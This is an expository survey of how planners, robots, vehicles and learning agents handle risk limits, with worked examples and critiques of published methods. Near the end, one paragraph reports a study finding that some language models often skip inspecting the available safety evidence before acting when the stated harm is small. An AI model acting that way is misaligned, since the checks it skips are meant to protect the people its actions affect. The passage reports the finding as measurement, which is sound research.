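A risk level that keeps changing also makes learning harder, because the best decision changes with it. Wang, Wang and Johansson (2025), in *Risk-Averse Learning with Varying Risk Levels*, calculate how much harder. They measure regret, which is the total by which the learner's CVaR exceeds that of the best decision at each step. For a learner that can see how its costs respond to small changes in its decision, and that has enough samples, the regret over T steps grows no faster than about

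T^(2/3) × (V_α + V_f)^(1/3)

where V_α adds up all the changes in the risk level and V_f adds up the changes in the costs themselves.

If the costs stay the same and the level moves once from 50% to 10%, V_α is 0.4. If the level switches between the two at each of 1,000 steps, V_α is about 400, and the bound is ten times as large. If the level keeps switching like this, the bound grows in proportion to T and no longer guarantees that the learner improves. Very low levels also make the bound larger, since one part of it grows with the inverse square of the lowest level used.

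In the accompanying simulation, a car park adjusts its prices as its target occupancy and risk level each change once, and the prices approach the new optimum. Wang and colleagues describe the change in risk level, from 0.5 to 0.8, as a move towards caution, but under their formula the higher level averages over a larger share of outcomes, which makes it less cautious. Their theory covers repeated decisions that do not affect the next situation, so it is only suggestive for a walking robot, whose position changes with every step.

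### Unfamiliar is not the same as dangerous

Schubert and colleagues argue that unfamiliarity and danger tend to go together. Training penalises failures, so the robot learns to avoid them, and the states around a failure remain unfamiliar. Unfamiliarity is still an imperfect sign of danger, since an agent may meet a harmless state for the first time or a dangerous one every day.

That reply is reasonable for falling over, but it doesn't cover dangers on the only route to the goal. A robot that uses an icy ramp every day gets to know it well, so ARA's signal falls towards zero and the robot acts on the average outcome on the most dangerous part of its route. DRL-ORA has the same gap in Wu and colleagues' experiments, where the agent is cautious about its own ignorance but neutral about chance. An agent that faces both kinds of uncertainty also needs a limit on known risks.

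The opposite error, being cautious about harmless novelty, has a better solution. In *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Zhou (2025) give the agent a probability distribution over possible models of the world, which it updates by Bayes' rule. The agent then judges each action by its average value under the least favourable of those models. They show that, once the agent has a fair amount of data, this lowers an action's estimated value in proportion to how much the possible next states differ in value. If those states are all equally good, the reduction is zero, so uncertainty about which one will follow doesn't make the agent more cautious, however great that uncertainty is.

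Hidden states weaken every version of this approach. In the database example, a live database may look exactly like the hundreds of test copies the agent has deleted before, so a signal based on appearance would be at its lowest when the agent was about to delete the live data.

### Caution slows learning

A cautious agent avoids what it doesn't know, so it may never find out that an unfamiliar route is safe. Schubert and colleagues saw this when they trained the four-legged robot without changes in friction or weight. Some runs did much worse than others, and the ones that did worse were those where the risk level stayed low. On an easier walking task, ARA earned about 23% more than a fixed risk level of 25%, but this closed less than a third of the gap between the fixed level and a robot that ignored risk.

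Researchers haven't settled whether an agent should start out cautious or bold. ARA is cautious at first and becomes less so as states become familiar. In Wu and colleagues' drone and knapsack-packing tasks, DRL-ORA's agent started with little caution and became more careful after the networks' outputs began to differ strongly. In their pole-balancing task, a hand-made schedule that moved from 10% to 90% and back did better than any fixed level they tried.

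Wang and Zhou offer two replies. First, caution based on ignorance fades as the agent gathers data. In their model, the reduction in estimated value shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the amount of data, so a hundred times as much data cuts the reduction to a tenth. Second, a cautious agent can still explore if its choices involve some chance. In the simplest version, an agent that attends to the worst 5% of cases draws 20 random values for each action from its current beliefs and judges the action by the lowest. An action it knows little about usually gets a low value, but occasionally all 20 draws are favourable and the agent tries it. Wang and Zhou prove that the average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero. Stronger caution slows this, and their bound on the shortfall grows roughly tenfold when the agent attends to the worst 5% of cases instead of the worst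 half.

Such a proof is of limited use when a failure is permanent. Regret counts a crash as one large loss that many later successes can outweigh, but a robot that destroys itself on its tenth attempt has no later successes. Developers can let the agent explore in a simulator, where crashes do no damage. The agent's familiarity with the simulator will then make it confident in any real situation that looks the same, even one that behaves differently.

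In *Ergodic Risk Measures*, Rojas and Lee (2025) require that an agent that never stops learning be able to calculate its risk with finite memory, and that new observations keep influencing its judgement. A CVaR for the total return up to a fixed date fails the second requirement because it ignores everything after that date. If the date moves to infinity, the calculation needs unlimited memory. Rojas and Lee argue that measures which reapply CVaR at every step also fail, since they are valid only if later information never reverses an earlier ranking of risks. They propose a new class of measures for agents that run indefinitely. Designers could also restart a fixed-length assessment at regular intervals, but each restart would give the agent a new limit, which is why the car on the racetrack took both curves too fast.

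## How do robots and vehicles manage changing risk in practice?

Engineers have traditionally made a machine safe by fixing its behaviour for the worst situation it could meet. Many warehouse robots, for example, stop whenever their planned path crosses a zone around a worker that is large enough to cover the worst move the worker could make. The usual alternative, according to *Engineering Dynamic Risk and Capability Models to Improve Cooperation Efficiency* (2022), is to keep people and robots apart altogether. Both methods waste time because the worst case is rare.

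Dynamic risk management estimates risk during operation instead of relying on a fixed assumption. The machine assesses its current situation and picks a speed, distance or operating mode to match. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) compares this to the way people operate dangerous equipment. According to the paper, the main goal is better performance, so the machine should do things that a worst-case design would forbid.

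### How far the vehicle can see

Suppose a driverless car approaches a bend and must be able to stop within the stretch of road it can see. If it travels at speed v, takes t seconds to react and brakes at a m/s², its stopping distance is

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

A car that reacts in 0.5 seconds, brakes at 6 m/s² and sees 20 metres ahead can stop within that distance from speeds up to about 46 km/h. If a wet road halves the braking, the maximum speed falls to 34 km/h.

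| Visible distance | Highest speed, dry road | Highest speed, wet road |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 46 km/h | 34 km/h |
| 40 m | 69 km/h | 51 km/h |

A designer who had to fix one speed for all four cases would choose 34 km/h. A car that measures its view and its grip can go twice as fast when both are good, but its safety then depends on those measurements. If it mistakes a wet road for a dry one and takes the 20-metre bend at 46 km/h, it hits a stationary obstacle at 33 km/h.

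The speeds in the table also protect only against something at the far end of the view. If a child steps out from behind a parked van 12 metres ahead, a car travelling at 30 km/h stops after 10 metres, but a car travelling at 46 km/h hits the child at 35 km/h. Whether the car should slow to 30 km/h for every parked van depends on how likely somebody is to step out, which can't be worked out from the stopping distance.

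### From sensor readings to an operating mode

Dynamic risk management runs as a loop. The machine monitors its surroundings and its own condition, including its brakes and sensors. It estimates how likely an accident is and how severe it would be, and chooses an operating mode that keeps the risk acceptable. If no mode does, it falls back to a safe state.

Schneider and colleagues estimate the machine's own condition separately, because the same fault can be harmless in one situation and dangerous in another. One of their tools is the conditional safety certificate, a set of if-then guarantees that safety engineers write and check in advance. Their example is a hay baler that controls the steering and speed of the tractor pulling it. The baler's manufacturer doesn't know which tractor a farmer will use, so the certificate lists what the baler can guarantee for each set of guarantees a tractor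 might provide. When the farmer connects the two, the software looks up that combination and can set a maximum speed for it.

*Multi-Partner Project* (Nikolaou, Savva and colleagues, 2025) applies such certificates to search-and-rescue drones. Each drone can continue its mission, hold its position, return to base or make an emergency landing, depending on how well it can navigate and how reliable its parts are. In one test, a drone's overheated battery dropped from 80% to 40% charge after 250 seconds. The drone returned to base at once for a battery change when it flew without the new software, but with the software it kept flying and finished its mission at about 510 seconds. Availability rose from 80% to 91%.

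The drone was set to abort when its estimated probability of failure reached 90%, which happened at about the time the mission ended. Most of the gain therefore came from a very loose limit. With a 10% limit, the drone would have had to land sooner.

### SINADRA: using clues about what people will do

Many measures of road risk rely only on positions and speeds. Time to collision, for instance, is the gap to the car ahead divided by how fast that gap is closing. A 30-metre gap closing at 5 m/s gives a time to collision of 6 seconds, whether the car ahead is nearing a green light or a traffic jam.

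*SINADRA* (situation-aware dynamic risk assessment; Reich and Trapp, 2020) proposes a monitor that also uses clues of the second kind. The monitor classifies the situation, predicts what other road users intend to do, turns those intentions into a range of possible paths, and rates the risk of the vehicle's next action. The predictions come from a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. Its inputs can include the road layout, light, weather and traffic rules.

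People's movements are especially easy to predict in warehouses, because the work schedule often shows where they are going. Fraunhofer's *On the road with autonomous vehicles* (2023), a research organisation's account of the method, explains that a robot can estimate how likely a worker is to cross its path from the worker's current task or from earlier movements at that spot. Suppose workers cross in 20% of encounters when their next item is on the far side of the aisle, and in 1% when it isn't. A robot built for the worst case stops every time, while one that stops only when the chance exceeds 2% can keep moving whenever the next item is on the near side.

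Fraunhofer IESE, the institute that developed SINADRA further, worked with Hitachi to adapt it for warehouse robots. The evaluation predicted that robots would spend 20% less time moving between places when they and the workers travelled in similar directions. This forecast is for favourable scenarios, and it doesn't show that the robots are equally safe, which would require counting collisions and near misses. In 2023 Fraunhofer said the method worked very well in simple environments such as warehouses, and that Hitachi planned to use it in driverless forklifts. The researchers were still developing it for robotaxis.

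Search-and-rescue drones use the SINADRA monitor to decide whether to rescan an area. When the camera software may have missed a person, the monitor estimates how serious that would be, and the drone rescans if the risk is high. In one scenario, the software's uncertainty exceeded 90% at high altitude, so the drone descended. Uncertainty fell to about 75%, and Nikolaou and colleagues report a detection accuracy of 99.8%. Getting a better observation was the easiest way to lower the risk, as it was with the database check.

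### STEP: adjustable caution on rough ground

A robot exploring a cave has to plan its path from laser scans with gaps in them. *STEP* (Fan, Otsu and colleagues, 2021) presents a planner for such places, built at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The planner divides the ground into a grid and estimates a hazard score for each cell, based on dangers such as collision, tipping over and slipping. Each estimate has a mean μ and a spread σ, which is larger where the scans are sparse or the robot is unsure of its own position.

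The planner then computes the CVaR of each cell as μ + kσ, assuming a Gaussian distribution. The factor k is 0.2 when the planner averages over the worst 90% of cases and 2.06 when it averages over only the worst 5%. The example below applies this formula to invented cells.

| Cell | Mean | Spread | CVaR, worst 90% | CVaR, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low rubble, seen clearly | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
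| Dark patch, seen from afar | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| The same patch, seen up close | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

A bold robot heads for the dark patch, while a cautious one heads for the rubble. If the cautious robot gets a better view of the patch, the penalty for crossing it halves, and the robot may choose the patch instead. Fan and colleagues saw the same pattern in an abandoned subway, where more caution closed narrow openings on the map and gave unknown regions a high penalty.

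To compare whole paths, the planner adds up the CVaRs of the cells, which assumes that every cell turns out badly. For 100 cells with equal and independent errors, this makes the allowance for uncertainty ten times larger than in the CVaR of the whole path. But if the robot has misjudged its position, the estimates for many cells are wrong at once, and the sum is closer to the path's actual CVaR.

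Fan and colleagues also want the robot to slow down in risky areas, but the formula they print caps its speed at a multiple of the risk, which would allow higher speeds where the risk is higher. If the planner finds no good path, it picks the best collision-free path from a stored library. If every stored path leads to a collision, the robot brakes as hard as it can.

When a robot is stuck on a pile of rubble with no safe way off, STEP gradually relaxes its caution until it finds an escape route. In contrast, Killough, Bauters and colleagues, in *Risk-aware Planning in BDI Agents*, recommend that robots in a team that must cross dangerous bridges one after another be more careful as fewer of them are left. The two rules suit different problems, because a trapped robot gains nothing by waiting, while the last robot in a team is worth more than the first. But STEP does not add up the risk across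 escapes, so a robot that gets stuck ten times may make ten risky escapes.

In 50 simulated runs on random maps, bolder settings generally produced shorter paths, while cautious ones produced long detours to avoid high costs. These simulations left out errors in the robot's position. The more convincing test took place in a California lava tube, where a four-legged robot covered 420 metres in 24 minutes and reached every goal safely. At its average speed of about 0.3 m/s, a robot with the reaction time and braking of the car above stops within 15 centimetres, so it can detect most hazards late and still avoid them. In *STEP*, Dixit, Fan and colleagues (2023) later added recovery manoeuvres and a choice of gait that depends on the risk. They tested the system in a cave, a mine and the final of an underground robotics competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA.

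### Deciding who bears the risk

On a road, the choice of path also determines who is in danger. Keeping well away from oncoming traffic, for example, may mean passing close to a cyclist. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a planner that makes this choice explicit. At every time step it does the following:

1. Generate many possible paths, and calculate the risk each one poses to every road user, as the probability of a collision times the expected harm.
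2. Sort the paths into four levels of validity, and keep only those at the highest level available. A path whose risk exceeds a set maximum drops to a lower level.
3. Score the remaining paths on risk, progress and comfort, or on risk alone if none is fully valid.
4. Follow the best path for one step and start again.

The planner therefore stays behind a cyclist if overtaking would exceed the maximum acceptable risk. But it can choose a path above the maximum if every other path is at least as risky, so the car always has a path to follow.

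The harm estimate comes from US crash records and is based on the probability of a serious injury. It depends mainly on how much each party's speed changes in the crash. When a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 48 km/h and the car's by about 2 km/h. The model leaves out property damage and personal traits such as age.

Minimising the total risk could still place most of it on one person. Suppose path A carries a risk of 1 in 100,000 for the car's passenger and 5 in 100,000 for a cyclist, while path B carries risks of 4 and 3 in 100,000. Path A has the lower total, 6 against 7. But the two people's risks differ by 4 on path A and by 1 on path B, so a planner that gives equal weight to the average risk and the difference chooses B. The full score also penalises the worst possible injury, even if it is unlikely, and gives somewhat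 less weight to the risk to people who caused the danger, for instance by breaking traffic rules. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights adjustable. They tested the planner in 2,000 scenarios and report that a car that favours its own passengers puts more risk on weaker road users.

Geisslinger and colleagues' planner may underestimate the risk of a path. The chances of hitting the same cyclist at successive moments are not independent, so the planner uses the largest of them as the risk for the whole path. If the chance is 0.1% at each of three moments, the true total could be anywhere from 0.1% to 0.3%. This planner uses the lower end of that range, while the planners described earlier use Boole's inequality, which gives the upper end. The upper end would be safer for a risk limit meant to protect people.

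### One manoeuvre or a whole year

The maximum acceptable risk applies to each path separately, so it isn't a risk budget. Suppose a car overtakes ten times a day, each time with a one-in-a-million chance of seriously injuring someone. A fleet of 1,000 such cars would cause between three and four serious injuries a year, even if every manoeuvre stayed within the limit. None of the three systems limits that yearly total.

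If authorities and standards set a numerical requirement at all, it tends to apply to the whole fleet. Geisslinger and colleagues quote the United Nations body for vehicle rules, which demands that an automated vehicle "shall not cause any non-tolerable risk". *Risk Management Core* (2023) lists several possible criteria that are more exact, such as deaths per year, severe accidents per year, or fewer harms overall than before. Comparing a car's manoeuvres with any of these criteria requires knowing how often each kind of situation occurs.

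Under ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, engineers rate hazards during development by their severity, how often the situation arises, and whether the driver could still prevent harm. Khastgir, Sivencrona and colleagues object that this analysis is static and doesn't meet the needs of automated driving (*Introducing ASIL inspired dynamic tactical safety decision framework for automated vehicles*). The third rating also depends on a driver, which a driverless car doesn't have. Schneider and colleagues agree that current standards give too little guidance for such systems.

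More recent research still compares estimated risk with tolerated risk. In *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), a design passes if its estimated remaining risk is below what society tolerates. According to the framework, backup parts help less when they share a cause of failure. Suppose two sensors each miss an obstacle once in 1,000 times. If their errors are independent, both miss it once in a million times. But if half of each sensor's misses happen in fog, which occurs 1% of the time, both miss it about 25 times in a million.

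The path a vehicle should take can also depend on how risk is measured. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) ranks a car's possible paths by rules such as avoiding collisions and keeping to the lane. In its example, the preferred path changes with the risk measure and the threshold. One combination amounts to a chance constraint that accepts a collision probability of up to 0.001, while judging by the worst case can favour a different path. The paper concludes that no path is best under every measure, but that a company can explain its choice to a regulator by stating the measure and threshold it used.

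### What the estimates rest on

These systems deal with few kinds of failure, and their designers can measure much of what goes into their risk estimates. STEP covers about half a dozen hazards, and engineers can check its height map against the real ground. Geisslinger and colleagues could fit their harm model to past crashes. A general-purpose software agent has no comparable list of the ways its actions can do harm.

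Long operating records give better estimates of how often common failures occur than of how often rare ones do. In the United States, human drivers cause roughly one death per 100 million miles. By the 3/p rule given earlier, a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is no higher, and a software update could make part of that record outdated.

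Camera software that relies on machine learning is the weakest part of the system, because nobody can prove that it will recognise a person in every situation. Schneider and colleagues suggest measuring its uncertainty while the machine runs, for instance by checking how closely new images resemble the training data. This uncertainty is frequently so high that the machine would react too often, so some methods combine readings from several moments.

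They also recommend protection in layers. The outer layers may use machine learning to predict risk, but a simple, conventionally built last layer can still stop the machine. This works well when the outer layers only add caution. If they can also relax a worst-case limit, the last layer must use the relaxed limit too, or the machine cannot go any faster. Safety then depends partly on the prediction being right. Schneider and colleagues call it an open question whether anyone can make these predictive models as dependable as ordinary safety software.

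### When the safe state is not safe

Most of these designs end in a stop. SAE J3016, the standard classification of driving automation, defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped state that a vehicle reaches when it can't or shouldn't continue its trip. To reach it, the vehicle performs what is often called a minimal-risk manoeuvre, which may be a stop in the lane or a move to the side of the road. At level 3, the system can instead ask the driver to take over. The sensors must then detect trouble early, because a car at 100 km/h covers 278 metres in the ten seconds a driver might need to get ready. Schneider and colleagues note that many people doubt today's sensors can detect trouble far enough ahead. At levels 4 and 5, the car must make the stop by itself.

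Stopping suited the truck in the trailer yard, but the safest fallback can depend on the situation. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Cruise told the US road safety regulator that its software had mistaken the crash for a side impact. Staying in the lane would have been safer there, but on a fast road a car stopped in the lane may cause another crash. A vehicle choosing between stopping in its lane and pulling over needs an accurate estimate of its situation, but that estimate is most likely to be wrong when it has to make this choice.

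Stopping can also fail when many vehicles do it together. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis normally treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes they wait for a remote worker to confirm that they can go. Waymo said that its cars passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but that so many asked for confirmation at once that answers came late and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waiting was a cautious choice for a single car, but the power cut was a shared cause, like the fog in the sensor example, and it made remote confirmation least available when the most cars needed it.

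Aircraft have even less choice, because a drone with a failing battery can't hold its position for long and an emergency landing may put people on the ground at risk. The drone therefore has to plan its flight so that it always has enough charge left to reach a safe landing place.

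## Is it rational to act under a risk budget, and how large should it be?

An operator sets a risk limit, such as 1%, and the planner or learning agent performs as well as it can within that limit. The standard theory of rational choice, expected-utility maximisation, includes no such limit. Under this theory, an agent assigns a value to every possible outcome, including failure, weights each value by its probability, and picks the action with the highest total. If failure has a value of −L, which stays the same from one decision to the next, an extra probability p of failing lowers the total by p × L, and the agent accepts that risk whenever the action gains more than p × L.

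For a single action, limiting the probability of harm can be equivalent to weighing the expected harm against the benefit. An action with benefit B and probability p of causing a loss L is worth its risk if p is below B/L. The 2% limit on deleting a database therefore makes sense if losing live data is 50 times as bad as the deletion is useful. If the deletion saves $20 of storage and losing the data would cost $100,000, the limit should be 0.02% instead.

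### One limit, many prices

Suppose one delivery drone may take up to a 1% risk of crashing each day, and another has no limit but takes a shortcut only if it saves at least 100 seconds per percentage point of risk. Rules like these are no longer equivalent when opportunities vary.

| Day | Shortcuts available | With a 1% limit | With a fixed price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | One saves 60 s at a risk of 0.4%, one saves 6 s at 0.6% | Takes both: 66 s, 1.0% | Takes the first: 60 s, 0.4% |
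| Busy | Three, each saving 60 s at a risk of 0.5% | Takes two: 120 s, 1.0% | Takes all three: 180 s, 1.5% |
| Both days | | 186 s, 2.0 points | 240 s, 1.9 points |

The drone that trades risk for time at a fixed rate saves more time than the drone with a risk limit, and takes slightly less risk. On the quiet day, the limited drone accepts 0.6 percentage points of risk to save 6 seconds, which makes sense only if avoiding a crash is worth at most 1,000 seconds. On the busy day, it refuses to accept 0.5 points to save 60 seconds, which makes sense only if avoiding a crash is worth at least 12,000 seconds. No single value fits both choices. The limit does imply a rate of exchange between risk and time on each day (the Lagrange multiplier that a planner can use to find its plan), but that rate depends on the options available that day.

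A limit checked only at the start can also favour a random choice. Under a 1% limit, an agent may not take an attractive action with a 2% risk, but it may toss a fair coin between that action and a safe but dull one, because the risk before the toss is only 1%. An expected-utility maximiser never gains from the coin, because the toss can't have a higher expected utility than the better of the two actions.

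*Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* compares chance constraints with models that penalize the corrective action needed after a constraint fails. It calls the chance-constrained approach "seriously deficient as a modeling technique" and finds little evidence that people who apply it take the necessary care.

That verdict is too harsh for an agent whose forecasts may be wrong. An agent that trades risk against benefit at a fixed rate has no cap on how large its estimate of the benefit can be. At 100 seconds per percentage point of crash risk, a certain crash counts as a loss of 10,000 seconds, so a drone that wrongly believes a shortcut saves three hours (10,800 seconds) would accept a certain crash to take it. A 1% limit on crash risk prevents that mistake, provided the drone's risk estimate is right. A limit is also easier for an outsider to check, because it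 doesn't require anyone to agree on what the benefits are worth.

Designers can let the agent choose using a penalty on risk and also set a limit somewhat above the risk it normally takes under that penalty. The drone takes a 1.5% risk on a busy day, so a 2% limit would leave its ordinary decisions unchanged and still block the absurd one. To size a budget roughly, designers can set the penalty first, simulate typical tasks to see how much risk a sensible agent takes, and put the limit somewhat above that.

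### Letting the limit rise with the reward

Vulcan, the planner for the imagined Europa mission, takes a middle course, with a limit that rises ever more slowly as the expected reward grows. Ayton and Williams leave the exact curve to the designers. One example would be

Δ(R) = 5% × R / (R + 100)

where R is the mission's expected reward. The first 100 units of reward raise the allowed risk from zero to 2.5%, the next 100 add 0.8 points, and the next 100 add 0.4. However rich the mission, the risk never reaches 5%.

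Under a sliding limit, whether one branch of a plan is acceptable depends on the other branches, so Vulcan uses a stricter test that it can apply to each possible course of events separately. The planner at first treats every sequence of safe states as acceptable, and tests a sequence only when it reaches the end of the mission. If the sequence fails, the planner deletes the last action and continues the search without that action. Any complete policy made only of sequences that pass is certain to stay under the curve.

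The stricter test also rules out some good policies, which reduced reward by an average of a few percent on problems small enough to solve exactly. In exchange, Vulcan ran 50 to 600 times faster than methods that explore every state, and it found in three minutes a policy for a problem with about 3.5 × 10^13 states.

The curve can still let the vehicle skirt obstacles for samples that are barely better. Vulcan maximizes reward among the plans the curve allows, so it ignores differences in risk between them. Suppose one plan has a reward of 200 and a risk of 0.5%, and another has a reward of 201 and a risk of 3.3%. The example curve allows a risk of 3.34% at a reward of 201, so the planner picks the second plan and accepts almost seven times the risk for half a percent more reward. If it instead subtracted a crash penalty, multiplied by the risk, from each plan's reward, it would pick the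 first plan unless the penalty were less than about 36 units.

### When free information lowers the score

Limits have a stranger effect on an agent that can find out more before it acts. Suppose an action earns a reward of 1 and fails if a hazard is present, and the probability of a hazard is 2%. The agent may act only if it believes that probability is at most 5%. It can first run a free test that is right 80% of the time.

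Without the test, the agent acts because the 2% probability of the hazard is within the limit. With the test, the probability of an alarm is 21.2% (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.2). An alarm raises the probability of the hazard to 7.5% (0.016/0.212), so the agent has to hold back. If there is no alarm, the probability of the hazard falls to 0.5% and the agent acts.

| | No test | 80% test | Perfect test |
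|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the agent acts | 100% | 78.8% | 98% |
| Expected reward | 1 | 0.788 | 0.98 |
| Chance of failure | 2% | 0.4% | 0 |
| Reward minus 20 per failure | 0.6 | 0.708 | 0.98 |

The test cuts failures by four fifths, yet an agent scored only on its reward within the limit does best by not looking.

In the usual theory, free information can't hurt, because an agent can always ignore it. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) proves a similar result for agents that judge each option by the least favourable of several probability distributions, but shows that it can fail when the agent has to act on the signal. The 5% limit puts the agent in that position because it doesn't let the agent ignore an alarm.

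Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, illustrated this puzzle with an example in which free information has a negative value under a chance constraint and perfect information is worse than a sample. In the table, the 80% test is worse than the perfect one because it raises so many false alarms. A test that detects half of all hazards and never raises a false alarm reproduces Blau's result. With that test the agent holds back 1% of the time and loses 0.01 of its reward, while with a perfect test it holds back 2% of the time and loses 0.02.

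Charnes and Cooper (1975), in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma*, separated the puzzle's negative values from its reversed order. Ten years later, Jagannathan proposed a utility function under which information behaves normally. LaValle (1987), in *Response to "Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models"*, objected that maximising this utility is not equivalent to solving the original problem, and that Blau's example therefore stands. Jagannathan's *Response* gave a counterexample to a result LaValle relied on. Nau (1987), in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited*, reviewed the exchange and used a numerical example to show how hard it is to explain the value of information in terms of chance constraints.

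In the last row of the table, the agent has a utility function that subtracts 20 for each failure. It takes the same actions as under the 5% limit, because a reward of 1 justifies a failure risk of up to 1/20. But it now gains 0.108 from the imperfect test and 0.38 from the perfect one, because its score counts every failure. Under the limit alone, a failure within the permitted 5% doesn't lower the agent's score, so it gets no credit for preventing one.

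The same thing can happen when the decision-maker and the person who sets the limit care about different costs. Li and Pozzi (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Overvaluation in Sequential Decision Making under Epistemic Constraints*, model the owner of a structure, such as a bridge, that can be intact, damaged or failed. Regulations require a repair once the probability of damage passes a threshold. A repair costs half as much as a failure for the owner, but only a quarter as much for society. The best threshold for society is 35%, while the owner would rather wait until about 60%.

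As long as the bridge stands and nobody measures it, the probability of damage rises towards one third, which is just below the 35% threshold for repair. An owner who never measures the bridge therefore never has to repair it before it fails. Just below the threshold, a free measurement is worth about −0.08 to the owner, in units of the cost of a failure, so the owner would pay to avoid it. Just above the threshold, measurements are overvalued instead. Even a very noisy one is valuable to the owner, because it might bring the probability back under 35% and make the repair unnecessary.

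Li and Pozzi also calculate what the threshold should be if measurements are always available. For society, it rises to 44% with a noisy sensor and 52% with a more precise one, since a regulator that expects good measurements later can wait for them. These higher thresholds are closer to the owner's own preference, so they reduce the owner's reluctance to take measurements. The right size for a limit thus depends on how much the agent will be able to observe and how bad a failure would be.

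Checking the limit only at the start would remove the agent's reason to avoid information. Before the test, the policy of acting whatever the result has a 2% chance of failure, which the limit allows, so the agent loses nothing by testing. But the agent then acts even after an alarm, when the chance of failure is 7.5%, as the cave rover does when it drives into a tunnel that is probably rocky. No placement of the limit avoids both problems, because testing must lower the expected reward of an agent that may act untested at a 2% risk but may not act after an alarm.

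Of the two, a limit on each belief gives more protection. If the agent never acts when it believes the chance of failure is above 5%, its overall failure rate should be at most 5% too. *Probably Approximately Knowing* (2020) proves this kind of guarantee under an independence assumption, and finds an unusual exception that involves an agent choosing its action at random. The drawback is that designers can't let an agent scored only on reward decide whether to gather information before acting. They can penalize it for failures within the limit as well, or require it to run every test that takes little effort before it acts.

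Some language models already skip such checks even when no risk limit gives them a reason to. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) measured how often models inspected the available safety evidence before acting. OpenAI's o3 did so 15% of the time when the possible harm was negligible and 89% when it was severe. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 rose from 85% to nearly 100%. The stated probability of harm mattered much less, changing inspection rates by at most 21 percentage points. For an agent that assigns a fixed penalty to failure, doubling the probability of a rare harm should matter about as much as doubling its severity. Part of the gap may come from how widely the experiment varied each factor, but the models also gave probability more weight in their explanations than in their behaviour.

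### Two acts below the limit, together above it

So far the limit has applied to one action at a time. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) raises a problem for any such limit. The paper criticizes a moral rule that forbids killing an innocent person whatever the benefit. Nobody can be certain who is innocent, so a defender of the rule may allow an act as long as the chance of breaking the rule is below some threshold.

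In their example, two skiers are heading down different slopes, and each will set off an avalanche that kills a different group of ten people. The only way to save a group is to shoot the skier who threatens it. The moral rule permits this if the skier means to kill and forbids it if the skier is simply unaware. Suppose the threshold is a 5% chance of innocence, and each skier has an independent 4% chance of being innocent.

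1. An act is permissible if its chance of killing an innocent person is below 5%, and wrong if the chance is above 5%.
2. Shooting either skier carries a 4% chance, whether or not the agent shoots the other. So each shot is permissible.
3. If each of two acts is permissible whether or not the agent does the other, doing both is permissible.
4. Shooting both carries a 7.84% chance of killing at least one innocent person. So doing both is wrong.

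The third and fourth steps contradict each other. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, defends the third against an obvious counterexample, in which cutting either the red wire or the blue wire may defuse a bomb but cutting both sets it off. The principle doesn't apply there, because whether it is right to cut one wire depends on whether the other is cut. The two shots don't depend on each other in this way, so the principle does apply to them.

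Huemer's own solution is to give up the threshold. If killing an innocent person counts against an act with some large but finite weight W, a chance p of doing so counts with weight p × W. Each shot then has a penalty of 0.04W and the pair has a penalty of 0.08W, so if each shot's benefit outweighs its penalty, the pair's does too. This is again a fixed penalty for failure. It implies that a large enough benefit could justify killing an innocent person for certain, which defenders of the absolute rule will not accept.

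In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) reject the fourth step. They argue that moral constraints protect individual people, so we should not add the two skiers' risks together. Neither skier faces more than a 4% chance of being wrongly shot, however many shots the agent fires.

Huemer replies with a wartime example in which the threshold is a 10% risk per person. A soldier can end the war either by shooting one man who has a 10.1% chance of being a non-combatant, or by letting a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroying it with a missile, killing its million innocent inhabitants. Each person in the ten cities faces a risk of only 10%, so the rule forbids the shot but permits the missile. An agent that serves many people would have the same flaw if its designers limited only the risk to each person, because it could harm somebody every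 day as long as the victims varied.

Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, also rejects the fourth step, but because only single choices have a moral status of their own. If each shot is permissible, both are permissible together, and the combined risk of 7.84% doesn't matter. This holds even if a marksman could hit both skiers with one bullet, since there are still two decisions to make. But if the only available shot is one bullet through both skiers, the agent faces a single choice with a 7.84% risk and has to let twenty people die. Tarsney admits that this result is extremely counterintuitive.

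Tarsney derives the threshold, which is rare in this debate. Suppose someone may have promised to help a friend this afternoon but would rather go to a football match. The outcomes, from worst to best, are breaking a promise, helping when there was no promise, enjoying the match with no promise broken, and keeping a promise. If the promise is at least 50% likely to exist, then for each of these outcomes, helping is at least as likely as the match to lead to something that good or better, and for some it is more likely. There is then no reason to prefer the match, however large or small the differences in value between the outcomes. Below 50%, this argument doesn't settle which to choose.

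A 50% limit is nearly useless as a guide to how large a risk budget should be. Tarsney points out that a judge shouldn't feel free to convict just because the chance of innocence is only 49%. The figure is an upper bound on the budget, and any stricter limit has to be justified by how bad the failure is, which again means assigning a penalty to failure.

A risk budget rules out the second step. The first shot uses 4 of the 5 available points, so the second is no longer permissible. Whether an act is allowed therefore depends on what the agent has already done. The total risk stays within the limit, but ten people die to avoid a 4% risk when the agent accepted an equal risk a moment earlier. Which ten die depends on which skier came first.

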